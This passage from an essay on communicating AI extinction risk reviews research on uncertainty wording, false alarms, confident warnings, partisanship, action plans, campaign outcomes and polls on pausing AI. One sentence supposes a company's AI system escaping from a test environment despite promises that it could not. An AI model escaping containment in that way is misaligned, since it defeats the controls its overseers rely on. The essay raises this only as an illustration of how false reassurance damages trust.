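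Larger experiments suggest that the wording of the uncertainty matters a good deal. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, gave people short texts about facts such as British unemployment or the number of tigers in India. Some people read only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also read a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that the true figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table combines four online experiments with 4,249 participants and shows effects in standard deviations, compared with the single figure:

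| Outcome | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The range had almost no effect on trust in the source, while the vague sentence reduced it slightly. This makes sense, because readers can see from a range how wrong the figure might be, rather than having to guess. Van der Bles and colleagues also ran an experiment on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Readers who saw a range thought the figure was less certain but trusted it, and the statisticians behind it, about as much as other readers did.

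These experiments concerned facts about the present or past, which statisticians can measure, but warnings about AI concern the future. Stanford University's *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019) describes a closer test by Lauren Howe, Jon Krosnick and others, who gave 1,174 American adults a forecast of sea-level rise. Some people read that the sea would rise about 4 feet over the next century. Others also read that the rise could be as little as 1 foot or as much as 7. Adding both limits raised the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points.

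Some people then read that storm surges could make the effects worse in unpredictable ways. Adding this warning removed the benefit, and the share with high trust was 4.9 points lower than among people who read only the 4-foot estimate. People seem to accept uncertainty more easily when the speaker can say how large it is. The results held across political parties and levels of education.

However, ranges don't always help with forecasts. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites a study of predicted COVID-19 deaths in which people trusted scientists less after reading a range than after reading a single number. The safest conclusion is that, on average, a clear range does little to reduce trust in a speaker and sometimes increases it, while a vague hedge is more likely to reduce it.

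### What readers think "unlikely" means

Readers often misunderstand probabilities described in words rather than numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, uses "very unlikely" for probabilities below 10% and "very likely" for those above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers what probabilities they thought the IPCC meant in sentences containing these phrases. When the sentences contained no numbers, the median answer for "very unlikely" was 33%. A quarter of the volunteers thought "very likely" meant less than 70%.

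Printing the intended range beside the words reduced the median for "very unlikely" to 17%, which was still too high. Giving readers a table of definitions helped less. Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports that members of the public took "very unlikely" to mean 41% on average, an even larger error. Fordham University describes a later study in which David Budescu and colleagues tested more than 11,000 people in 24 countries. They again found that people interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than intended. Adding numbers doubled the share of people who understood the most extreme terms correctly.

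Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues report another disadvantage of the word "unlikely" in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. In one of their eight experiments, people thought "unlikely" and "a small possibility" both meant a roughly 20% chance. But 97% of those who read "unlikely" gave a reason why the event wouldn't happen, compared with 20% of those who read "a small possibility". People who read "unlikely" were also about twice as likely to think the scientist disagreed with other scientists (48% vs. 22%).

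A writer who calls a catastrophe "very unlikely" can mislead readers, who may overestimate the probability yet think mainly about why the catastrophe won't happen. Writing "a small chance, about 10%" largely avoids both problems.

### Rewriting a 10% chance of extinction

Suppose a researcher says, "There is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction." The number is clear, but the rest of the claim isn't. Listeners can't tell what period it covers, whether it assumes new safety laws, or how she arrived at it. Some may imagine that she calculated it from data, as an insurer calculates the risk of a house fire. She could instead say:

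> I think there is a small chance, about 10%, that AI will kill everyone or permanently take control away from people by 2100, if companies keep building more powerful systems under today's rules. There are no past cases to calculate this from, so the figure is my own judgement, based mainly on how hard it is to check what these systems will do. Other researchers disagree with me. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%. Some well-known researchers put the chance below 1%, and others put it above 90%.

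The new version shows that "extinction" was shorthand for a wider group of outcomes. If she had meant only human deaths, she might have needed a lower number. The new version also gives a date and makes clear that the estimate assumes no new rules.

The rewrite follows most of Budescu and colleagues' advice to the IPCC: define the event precisely, explain where the uncertainty comes from, and use both words and numbers. They also recommend giving a range that reflects the strength of the evidence, which is harder for AI risk. A forecast of 1 to 7 feet of sea-level rise is a range of sizes, whereas "below 1%" and "above 90%" are different people's opinions about whether something will happen at all, and listeners may conclude that nobody knows anything.

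The honest version may persuade fewer people. Its admission that nobody can calculate the risk resembles the storm-surge sentence that reduced trust in climate scientists. In the AI Impacts survey, people also tended to lower their estimates after seeing counterarguments. But an opponent can't embarrass the researcher by revealing a disagreement she has already described. An experiment could test this by showing people each version, followed by an opponent's reply.

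Even if an interview leaves time for only two sentences, a researcher can say what her estimate is based on and how widely others disagree: "I'd put it at about one in ten, but that's a judgement, not a calculation. Other researchers say anything from under one in a hundred to over nine in ten."

### False alarms and forecasts with dates

A speaker's earlier warnings also affect their credibility. Psychologists call the loss of trust after false alarms the cry-wolf effect. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes laboratory experiments in which Shlomo Breznitz threatened people with painful electric shocks and then cancelled them. Each false alarm made the next warning less believable. The article also describes Carnation, a town in Washington state where a dam-failure siren went off by mistake eight times in four years. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found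 that nobody else was coming.

Tornado warnings provide better evidence, because the United States issues many of them and about three-quarters are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and estimated that a similar tornado would kill 12% to 29% more people where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. They did not observe whether people ignored the warnings, and regions with more false alarms may differ in other ways.

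Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning. Those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter, but they didn't seem to know that their county had more. About 65% of all respondents rated the frequency of false alarms as 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("very frequent"), although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. A 2019 survey of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States, which Nautilus also describes, found that residents of areas with many false alarms still took shelter at high rates.

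Experiments avoid the problem of comparing different regions. In one, people used overnight forecasts to decide whether to salt icy roads. According to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), people who received 38 false alarms trusted the advice less and followed it less often than people who received 29. The effect was moderate. The experiment's most practical lesson, reported in PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, is its suggestion that weather warnings work best when they include a probability.

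Together, these studies suggest that repeated false alarms do some damage, but that people often forgive them. The reason for a false alarm also seems to matter. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, many distinguished reasonable warnings about storms that happened to miss from unjustified warnings. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies to be open with the public, which can reduce scepticism and increase trust.

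AI forecasts with dates carry a similar risk. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes a scenario in which AI quickly surpasses human abilities. Its authors presented it as one possible future, but if 2027 ends without superintelligence, critics will probably quote the title and leave out that qualification. The next warning from the same people might then be harder to believe.

Forecasts with low probabilities are especially easy to misjudge. Someone who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 expects that it won't happen. If ten people gave such forecasts about ten unrelated dangers, and all had the odds exactly right, there would still be a 35% chance (0.9^10) that none of the catastrophes occurred, in which case the public would see ten false alarms. A warning can also look false because it led people to prevent the disaster.

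A forecast without dates is impossible to check and easy to put off, though it spares the forecaster the embarrassment of a missed date. A forecaster can instead predict something people can check before any catastrophe, such as AI systems completing month-long software projects without help by a certain year. If the systems fall short, the forecaster can say so and revise the larger estimate. If they succeed, people have a reason to take the rest of the forecast more seriously.

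False reassurance can also damage trust. In an experiment by Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, reported in Nautilus, people decided whether to pay for protection against extreme seasons. People whose forecasts often raised false alarms bought less protection than those with accurate forecasts, while people whose forecasts often missed real dangers bought more, because they stopped trusting forecasts of safety. An AI company that promises its systems can't escape from a test environment may cause the same distrust if one of them escapes.

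### Soares's case for confident warnings

Nate Soares argued in a 2025 MIRI essay that people should speak openly about extinction, and that they weaken their warnings by seeming ashamed of them. Listeners pick up on social cues, he wrote, so a speaker who treats extinction as an embarrassing topic teaches them to do the same. He argued that speakers are more likely to get a serious response if they present it as an obvious and serious problem. He also thinks they can speak with authority, because Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and highly cited researchers share the concern.

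Other research gives Soares some support. *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, Howe's account of the sea-level experiment, describes the "confidence heuristic", the common finding that people are most persuasive when they sound sure of themselves. Howe and her colleagues ran the experiment partly because scientists often can't honestly sound certain. Soares's appeal to famous names has less support, since the argument from expert opinion did worst in the AI Impacts survey.

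Soares's own evidence is mostly anecdotal. At one dinner, he encouraged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest suggestion was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he worried more about superintelligence wiping out humanity, and that it could begin in as little as three years. Soares also describes praise for his book from people he was only distantly connected to, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry. A friend who had helped draft SB 1047, and disagreed with him about the bill, admitted that the endorsements were somewhat surprising.

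The dinner shows that some officials are already more worried than the people who brief them, so a mild warning may tell them nothing new. It doesn't show that a blunt warning would persuade a sceptical official. Soares acknowledges that some colleagues think politicians were telling him what he wanted to hear. The endorsements have a similar weakness, because people who disliked the book had little reason to write to its authors. Soares had no milder version of the book for comparison. When he wrote the essay, no member of Congress who had praised the book privately would endorse it in public.

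Soares's advice conflicts less with the research on uncertainty than it may seem to. He uses "courage" to mean being open about one's beliefs, and he accepts that arrogance and overconfidence can cause a backlash. A speaker can be confident and blunt while still uncertain about the outcome, for example by saying "I think there's a 10% chance that this kills everyone, and I'm frightened by it" without hesitation or apology. A reader who replied to the MIRI essay said that good blunt statements leave listeners free to disagree, whereas softer ones can pressure them by assuming that everyone already agrees. If so, blunt warnings may provoke less reactance than people expect.

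A trial could separate the effect of how confident a speaker sounds from the effect of which danger they describe. An actor could record four versions of a warning, speaking either confidently or hesitantly and focusing on either extinction or a milder danger such as cyberattacks. Researchers would randomly assign each viewer to one version or to an unrelated video. They would then ask how competent and honest the speaker seemed, measure support for a law and count how many viewers contacted a legislator. If Soares is right, the confident video about extinction should do best.

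With about 3,100 viewers across the four warnings, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.1 from either manner or content. A further test could compare a speaker who says "10%" with one who says that disaster is almost certain. Officials may react differently from voters, so a similar trial with legislators' staff would be closer to the private meetings Soares describes.

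### Marketing, regulatory capture and moral panic

As warnings became more prominent in 2025 and 2026, critics increasingly attacked the motives of the people giving them. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, because it feared what criminals could do with it. Fast Company reports that Sam Altman, who runs its rival OpenAI, called this "fear-based marketing". Soon afterwards, OpenAI released its own security tool and restricted access to it too.

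OpenAI's decision fits both explanations of Anthropic's. Companies may restrict such tools because they are dangerous, because restriction makes them seem impressive, or for both reasons. A better test of motive is how much a company gives up. Turning away customers for a year is stronger evidence of sincere concern than a press release, especially if rivals are still selling to them. But motive can't prove whether the danger is real, because a company can exaggerate a real danger for profit and a sincere scientist can be wrong.

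Other critics suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves from competition. Soares quotes J.D. Vance's complaint that AI regulation would "entrench the tech incumbents". The worry is reasonable for some proposals, such as a costly licence that every developer must buy. But it fits SB 1047 poorly, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Campaigners can best answer the charge by supporting rules that fall mainly on the largest companies.

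Before the midterm elections of November 2026, a column on the conservative website Townhall called the fear of AI a "moral panic", a sociological term for public alarm far out of proportion to a threat. The column blamed Dario Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk for stirring up fear of their own industry, and accused Musk of seeking regulatory capture. It praised President Trump for leadership and reported that he had dismissed the alarm as a "hoax" that week.

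Calling something a moral panic assumes that the danger is small, which is the point in dispute. The column's evidence for a sudden panic is also weak. It compared a December 2025 poll about data centres with the September 2026 Politico poll about AI destroying humanity, but answers to such different questions can't show that opinion changed. In 2023, YouGov had already found widespread worry about extinction. The column does accept that some dangers are real, such as a chatbot telling a troubled teenager how to harm herself.

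Some critics who are much less friendly to AI companies also blame them for frightening people. Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly*, argues that "fearmongering" and tactless remarks by industry figures have alienated the public, and cites the rise in concern that Pew has recorded since 2021. But concern had reached its present level by 2023, so the warnings of 2026 can't have caused that rise. They may have stopped concern from falling, or changed what people are concerned about.

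Fast Company also mentions that someone attacked Altman's home with a Molotov cocktail, and suggests this is a bad sign for the industry's image. It reports no motive, and without evidence about what the attacker believed or had read, we can't tell whether warnings about AI played any part.

### Whether AI is becoming a partisan issue

A president who calls the danger a hoax could make concern about AI a mark of party loyalty, as happened with climate change. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment on this question, a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Participants read either no statement or one by a fictional politician who was pessimistic, optimistic or balanced about the technology. The pessimistic politician said that AI and automation would destroy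 jobs and promised to protect workers. The optimistic one promised to promote the technology, and the balanced one described both possibilities and promised to do both.

Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three real petitions on the website Change.org. The table shows the answers of people who read no statement, and how far each statement moved them:

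| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |

The pessimistic statement increased demand for government action but not willingness to sign a petition. The balanced statement also increased demand for government action, but it made people less willing to sign any petition. Campaigners who present both sides may therefore discourage action, although the balanced politician had also promised to satisfy everyone, which may have made a petition seem unnecessary. About 43% of the whole sample said they were willing to sign a petition, but roughly 3% did.

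Battiston and colleagues found no significant differences in these effects between left and right or between countries. The statements also tended to weaken people's existing opinions instead of hardening them. For example, the pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among people who started out optimistic. When the researchers questioned 2,991 participants again about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

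These results suggest that Americans had not divided along party lines over AI by late 2024. They don't show what happens when real leaders take sides, because the fictional politician had no party. People often adopt their party's position on subjects they know little about, and only 24% of those who read no statement knew that chatbots work by prediction. The experiment was also about jobs and took place before the backlash of 2026, so it is not a basis for predicting how Republicans would respond to Trump's dismissal of wider dangers.

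According to Townhall, majorities of both Democrats and Republicans told Politico's pollsters in 2026 that AI could destroy humanity. The column also notes that Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, spoke at the same anti-AI event in Washington. But in a Pew poll that year, Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to say AI was very important to their vote, and Barack Obama wanted Democratic candidates to campaign on regulating it. Voters in both parties still largely share the fear, but they may be starting to disagree about how much it should matter in an election.

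Researchers could run a new version of the experiment that relies on the same warning, attribute it to Trump, Sanders, Bannon or a scientist with no party, and compare how Democrats and Republicans respond. Until someone does, a campaign that needs votes from both parties has good reason to find speakers each side already trusts.

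## Giving people something specific to do

In *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior*, Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965) compared frightening people with telling them exactly what to do. They chose a very easy protective step, a free tetanus injection, and gave Yale students either a more or a less frightening booklet about tetanus. Some students also received a plan: a campus map with the health centre marked, the times when it gave injections, and a suggestion that they look through their week for a convenient time to go.

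The frightening booklet improved students' opinion of the injection and strengthened their intention to get it, but it made no difference to how many got it. Measuring only attitudes and intentions would have made the booklet look effective. About 28% of the students with a plan got the injection, compared with 3% of those without one.

Each of those two groups had only about 30 students, so the 3% was a single student. An experiment of that size could easily miss the modest effect of fear on behaviour that later reviews found. Leventhal and colleagues also concluded that people needed some arousal before they would act, so the map alone would probably have achieved little. Popular accounts simplify the study. Ethos3's *How to Boost Your Persuasion By 25%* describes a frightening booklet that failed and a later one, with a plan, that succeeded, but the researchers varied fear and planning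 in the same experiment.

### From intending to acting

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer later distinguished two kinds of intention. A goal intention is a decision to do something, such as "I'll get a tetanus injection." An implementation intention adds when, where and how, as in "After Tuesday's lecture I'll walk to the health centre." Implementation intentions help because the person has already made the small decisions that would otherwise give them a reason to put off acting.

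Goal intentions predict behaviour only moderately well. *Application of protection motivation theory and cultural tightness-looseness for predicting individuals' compliance* cites studies in which intentions explained 19% to 38% of the variation in behaviour. Those are correlations, and campaigners can learn more from experiments that change people's intentions. In 2006 Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 such experiments, which strengthened intentions by d = 0.66 on average but changed behaviour by only d = 0.36.

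Comparing different people can easily exaggerate this gap between intention and action. *Intention and Attitude to Accept a Pertussis Cocooning Vaccination* illustrates the gap with one survey in which 78% of Dutch parents were willing to accept a whooping-cough vaccination and another in which 22% of people living with a baby in Germany had received one. But nobody followed the Dutch parents to see whether they got vaccinated.

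Planning narrows the gap, though usually by less than it did at Yale. Gollwitzer and Sheeran's 2006 review of 94 tests found an average effect of d = 0.65. Large trials in everyday settings tend to find much smaller effects. Katherine Milkman and colleagues sent reminders to employees of an American company that offered free flu vaccinations. About 33% of those who received an ordinary reminder got vaccinated, compared with 37% of those whose reminder also had blanks for a date and time. That is an effect of about d = 0.10, while the Yale result converts to about 1.3.

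Planning can also help with political actions. Before the 2008 Pennsylvania primary, David Nickerson and Todd Rogers had callers ask voters when they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. The questions raised turnout by about 4 percentage points among the people the callers reached. They worked only for people who lived with no other eligible voters, perhaps because people who live with other voters already make plans together.

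All of these people had something they could do on their own, and most already approved of it. A plan can't do much for someone who doesn't want to vote.

### What a worried reader can do about AI

Warnings about some present AI harms can include a step as simple as getting the tetanus injection. A family can agree on a code word that a fraudster with a cloned voice wouldn't know. Parents can check the settings on a child's chatbot and read some of the conversations with the child. These steps give a family some protection even if no other family takes them.

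Precautions such as code words do nothing about existential risk, because they don't change what AI companies build. A writer who ends an extinction warning with advice about code words gives readers something they can do (self-efficacy) but no reason to think it would prevent extinction (response efficacy). The advice might also make them less willing to do anything more. Elke Weber has described a "single action bias", in which people who take one step against a danger feel less need to take another, although the evidence for it is mixed.

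Political steps address the right danger, but a call to a senator helps only if enough other people call, the law passes, and it works even if other countries have no such law. A campaigner can make the call as easy as a visit to the health centre, but can't make those conditions more likely just by writing a better leaflet.

### Messages about political efficacy

Political efficacy is the belief that one can take part in politics (internal efficacy) and that doing so makes a difference (external efficacy).

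Lauren Feldman and P. Sol Hart reported in 2014 that American network news rarely discussed the effects of climate change and possible actions in the same broadcast, so viewers often heard about the threat without a remedy. In a study published in 2016, they gave a national sample of Americans news stories that differed in how they described political action, including how easy it is and whether politicians respond. Stories with encouraging information influenced people's intentions to take political action partly by making them more hopeful. People who believed more strongly that they could act and that acting would work also intended to do more, but a single news story had limited influence on those beliefs.

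Feldman and Hart, like Roniger, randomly assigned what people read but not how they felt about it, and they measured only intentions. The success of Goldwert and colleagues' message about the Sunrise Movement is better evidence, because people in that experiment could actually write a letter or sign a petition. The message also described something that activists had achieved, which is harder to dismiss than a general assurance that politicians listen.

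No comparable experiment on AI seems to exist. Roniger's hopeful article made people more confident that regulation would work, which is different from being confident that their own calls could bring it about.

### What AI campaigns have asked for, and what followed

ControlAI, a non-profit organisation that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, provides tools that help people write to their representatives. ControlAI (2026) reports that between December 2024 and January 2026, more than 30,000 people used these tools to contact lawmakers, and that American and British lawmakers received more than 160,000 messages. ControlAI is the only source for these figures, which don't measure what anyone did in response to the messages.

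*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, reports that British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails and estimates that these directly led about 5 to 10 parliamentarians to sign ControlAI's statement, or at least 1,000 emails per signature. Both writers belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they declare the conflict of interest. Nobody has compared parliamentarians who received the emails with similar ones who did not, so the true number of signatures the emails produced could be higher or lower.

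Private meetings seem to have been more effective. About half of the politicians who were briefed and had not already backed the campaign then signed, although those who agree to a meeting about superintelligence are probably more open to the subject than their colleagues. By 5 May 2026, 125 members of the British and devolved parliaments had signed. Friedman (2025) reported an earlier total in *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*, but took it from ControlAI's blog, so the article isn't independent confirmation. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* page lists some of the signatories.

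The statement calls for binding regulation and says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. Its only claim about extinction is that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called the risk a global priority. A politician can therefore sign it without believing that AI might kill everyone.

Two debates in the House of Lords followed. In March 2026, 11 MPs also backed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The House of Commons had not yet considered the amendment when lgonza's assessment appeared. The debates and the amendment are on the public record, so people can check them without relying on ControlAI. It is harder to establish whether they would have happened without the campaign.

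The protests are still small, but they have grown. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimates that about 300 people attended the London march of February 2026 at its peak, up from a few dozen at a protest the previous summer, though an organiser counted 500 over the whole day. ETV Bharat's *'One Of The Most Pressing Issues:' Protesters March Against AI In London* (2026) puts attendance at PauseAI UK's march on 21 November at roughly 1,000, while Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* mentions only "hundreds". A march in San Francisco drew just over 200, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. Aleesa Carbo, who marched there, said that demonstrations alone may not be enough but could lead more people to contact their representatives.

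| Action | Count | Who counted | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages to American and British lawmakers | More than 160,000 | ControlAI | Collaborators credit the British emails with 5 to 10 signatures |
| Parliamentarians signing the statement | 125 by May 2026 | ControlAI, which publishes names | Debates and a proposed amendment followed |
| London march, February 2026 | 300 at its peak, or 500 over the day | Transformer; an organiser | None beyond larger later protests |
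| London march, November 2026 | "Hundreds" to roughly 1,000 | Yeni Şafak; ETV Bharat | None yet |

The February marchers wanted the heads of AI companies to support a pause publicly. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for companies to pace their progress, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed the idea, as SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) recounts. This was a step towards what the marchers wanted, but it fell short of a pause. These statements came seven months after the march and only days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning and a senior colleague agreed with him, so those events are a likelier cause than the march.

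Unlike these counts, an experiment can provide evidence of influence. In a study published in 2015, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which Michigan state legislators would receive calls from constituents about a bill against bullying in schools. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. Calls about AI may influence legislators less, since companies lobby on the subject and party leaders have taken positions. Still, the result is good evidence that calls from constituents can change votes. It also supports the campaign website *AI Action*, which gives Germans step-by-step instructions for contacting members of parliament and describes a phone call as one of the most effective ways to reach them.

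### How many people want a pause

Far more people say they want a pause in AI development than have marched for one. In the September 2026 Politico poll, 48% of Americans favoured a pause, 31% favoured continuing and 22% didn't know, according to The Blaze. Support was higher on the left (58%) than on the right (44%). Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports similar results in five other countries, with support lowest in Germany (45%) and highest in Britain (51%).

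More Americans wanted a pause than thought AI posed a significant or near-certain risk of destroying humanity (37%). Some of them must have had other reasons, and the question offered one. People who chose a pause also agreed that AI is already "good enough", a view that someone could hold without worrying about extinction. Other polls have found higher support with different wording:

| Poll | What people chose between | In favour | Against |
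|---|---|---|---|
| Axios (July 2023) | Slowing AI development or speeding it up | 72% | 8% |
| Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) | Supporting or opposing a temporary pause on systems that outperform humans at most tasks, until there are stronger regulations | 67% | 16% |
| The Blaze (September 2026) | Pausing because AI is good enough, or continuing for further benefits | 48% | 31% |

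Measured support falls over time, but the poll questions differ too much to show a real decline. A temporary pause with a condition for ending it is a milder proposal than a stop on the grounds that AI is already good enough. The phrase "further benefits" also reminds people of what they would give up. In the same month as the Politico poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A campaign for a pause therefore has to say what would pause, and until when, before it can claim majority support.

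### Why so few worried people act

In a Yahoo/YouGov (2025) survey of 1,770 American adults in October 2025, 53% said AI was likely to destroy humanity, and 63% said it was likely to become so advanced that people can't control it. SmarterArticles compares the 53% with the 300 marchers in London and concludes that almost nobody has acted on the belief. This comparison has the same problem as the whooping-cough surveys, because the worried people were American and the marchers were in Britain.

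Other causes make a better comparison. ControlAI's 30,000 letter-writers are about 0.01% of American and British adults, which is close to the estimate, cited earlier, that fewer than 0.01% of people take part in grassroots climate activism. The total for AI must be higher, because ControlAI is only one campaign. Most people do very little about most of the dangers that worry them, and AI may not be unusual. Battiston and colleagues came closest to measuring the gap between worry and action in the same people, and found that far fewer signed a petition than had said they would.

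Low efficacy probably explains part of this. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, only 22% of adults had a favourable opinion of Congress. More people thought each party's members cared about scoring political points than thought they cared about passing laws, by 47% to 27% for Democrats and 48% to 28% for Republicans. People who think this poorly of Congress have little reason to expect a call to help. In the poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, few Americans said either party had an advantage in handling AI. But these questions measure trust in politicians in general, not whether worried people had considered calling and decided it was pointless.

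AI's low salience is another likely cause. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, nearly 8 in 10 voters said government action on AI regulation was extremely or very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Yet very few voters in Jain's poll, which began that month, named AI as a top issue. SmarterArticles also notes that AI was not among the 16 worries listed in a March 2026 Gallup survey, but this is weak evidence because people couldn't choose a worry that wasn't on the list. If salience matters, the warnings of September 2026 should have led to more action. The larger London march in November fits that prediction, but it also fits other explanations, including the growth of the groups that organised it.

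The usefulness of AI explains less of the public's inaction than one might expect. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them helpful, and people may be reluctant to oppose something that helps them every day. If so, heavy users should want much less regulation than non-users. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), 63% of heavy users said there was too little regulation, compared with 70% of light users and 71% of non-users. Heavy users were less likely to want more regulation, but most still did. People can use a chatbot and want a testing law, just as drivers can support speed limits. Usefulness also can't explain why non-users do so little, and 42% of adults in the Yahoo/YouGov survey had never used a chatbot.

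Some of the worry may not be firmly held. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 61% said it was likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, while 63% expected it to become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it. These figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% of adults must have agreed with both statements. The two beliefs are compatible, since a system could escape control without being cleverer than people, but they are an odd pair, and many people may have judged each statement separately without thinking much about either. The answers also add up to 100% without anyone choosing "not sure", although 17% chose it when the same survey asked how AI would affect their own lives. People without an opinion about human extinction seem to have had to give one anyway.

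The stronger answers are therefore a better guide to how many people might act. Only 20% thought it very likely that AI will destroy humanity. Many people also seem to think AI will harm others more than themselves, since 47% expected it to have a mostly negative effect on humanity but only 32% expected that for their own lives.

Loosely held answers and low salience probably account for much of the gap, since both apply to large numbers of people. Low efficacy matters most for the smaller group who are sure of the danger and think about it often. A specific request, such as a phone number to call, can help that group, but everyone else isn't yet wondering what to do.

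### Rewriting a vague request

Many warnings end with a line such as "Take action on AI before it's too late." A reader who agrees still has to work out whom to contact, about what and when. In *The Good Talk!*, a planned trial on conversations about COVID-19 vaccines, researchers ask participants to choose a person to talk to, a time and an opening sentence. The same three choices work for a call to a senator. Here is a version for an invented bill:

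> On Thursday the Senate will vote on a bill to require independent testing of the most powerful AI systems before release. If you want it to pass, you could call your senator's office on Wednesday, at the number below. You could pick a time now, such as your lunch break, and begin the call with, "I live in Dayton, and I'd like the senator to vote for the AI testing bill." The call takes about two minutes. Your call is very unlikely to decide the vote, but many calls together can influence it. In one experiment, state legislators were about 12 percentage points more likely to support a school bullying bill after constituents phoned them. The effect may be smaller here because AI companies are lobbying against this bill. If the bill passes, testing should catch some dangerous systems, but nobody can promise that it will catch them all.

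The first paragraph gives readers a plan but lets them decide whether and when to call. The second gives them a reason to think calls can work. A campaigner might want to cut the doubts it includes, because they weaken the claim that calling works. Nobody has measured how much those doubts would reduce the number of calls.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the message can't promise more. Suppose 50 calls raise the chance that a senator votes yes by 5 percentage points, and that senator's vote has a 1 in 20 chance of deciding the result. The calls then raise the bill's chance of passing by 0.25 percentage points (0.05 × 0.05), and each caller's share of that increase is 1 in 20,000. Some readers will think that's worth two minutes' work on a law that could affect everyone, and others won't.

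Researchers could repeat the Yale experiment with this request. They would give each group a more or a less frightening warning about AI, with either the vague ending or the specific one. Each group would also get its own phone number that forwards calls to the senator's office. Counting the calls would show whether fear, the plan or only the two together led people to call.

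## When a warning informs and when it manipulates

The invented message asking people to call about an AI testing bill included the caveats that one call is very unlikely to decide the vote and that tests may miss some dangerous systems. Whether a campaigner should cut those caveats depends on the purpose of the message.

### Two standards of success

In *Improving Risk Communication* (1989), a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, proposed judging risk communication by whether people understand the issue better and feel adequately informed, within the limits of what anyone knows. The committee expected people with different values to keep disagreeing afterwards. By this standard, a warning about AI can succeed with a reader who understands the testing bill and decides to oppose it.

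Campaigns usually judge a warning by whether people do what it asks. The committee knew that many organisations do this but chose not to advise them on it, because it thought that making communicators more persuasive might serve their own interests while making risk communication worse overall.

The National Research Council committee wrote mainly for government agencies and large companies. It advised officials who want to advocate unusually strongly to seek approval through the democratic process. A campaign group has more freedom, since nobody expects it to be neutral about its own bill. But the committee also said that suppressing relevant information is wrong and usually ineffective in the long run, and campaigners will find that harder to dismiss. Cutting the sentence about how little one call achieves might bring in more calls, but readers would know less about what they were doing.

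### Five rules for informing people

In 2020 Michael Blastland and colleagues published five rules for communicating evidence. The table applies them to a campaign for an AI testing law:

| Rule | What the campaigner could not do |
|---|---|
| Inform, not persuade | Write a message in order to win support for the law |
| Offer balance, not false balance | List the law's benefits without its costs, or present weak and strong evidence as equal |
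| Disclose uncertainties | Say that AI "will" escape human control |
| State the quality of the evidence | Present a researcher's personal estimate as a measurement |
| Inoculate against misinformation | Leave a common misunderstanding uncorrected because it helps the campaign |

A campaigner cannot follow the rule against persuading people but can follow the other four. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) point out in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* that a message could include all the recommended information and still openly recommend a choice, though they did not test such a message.

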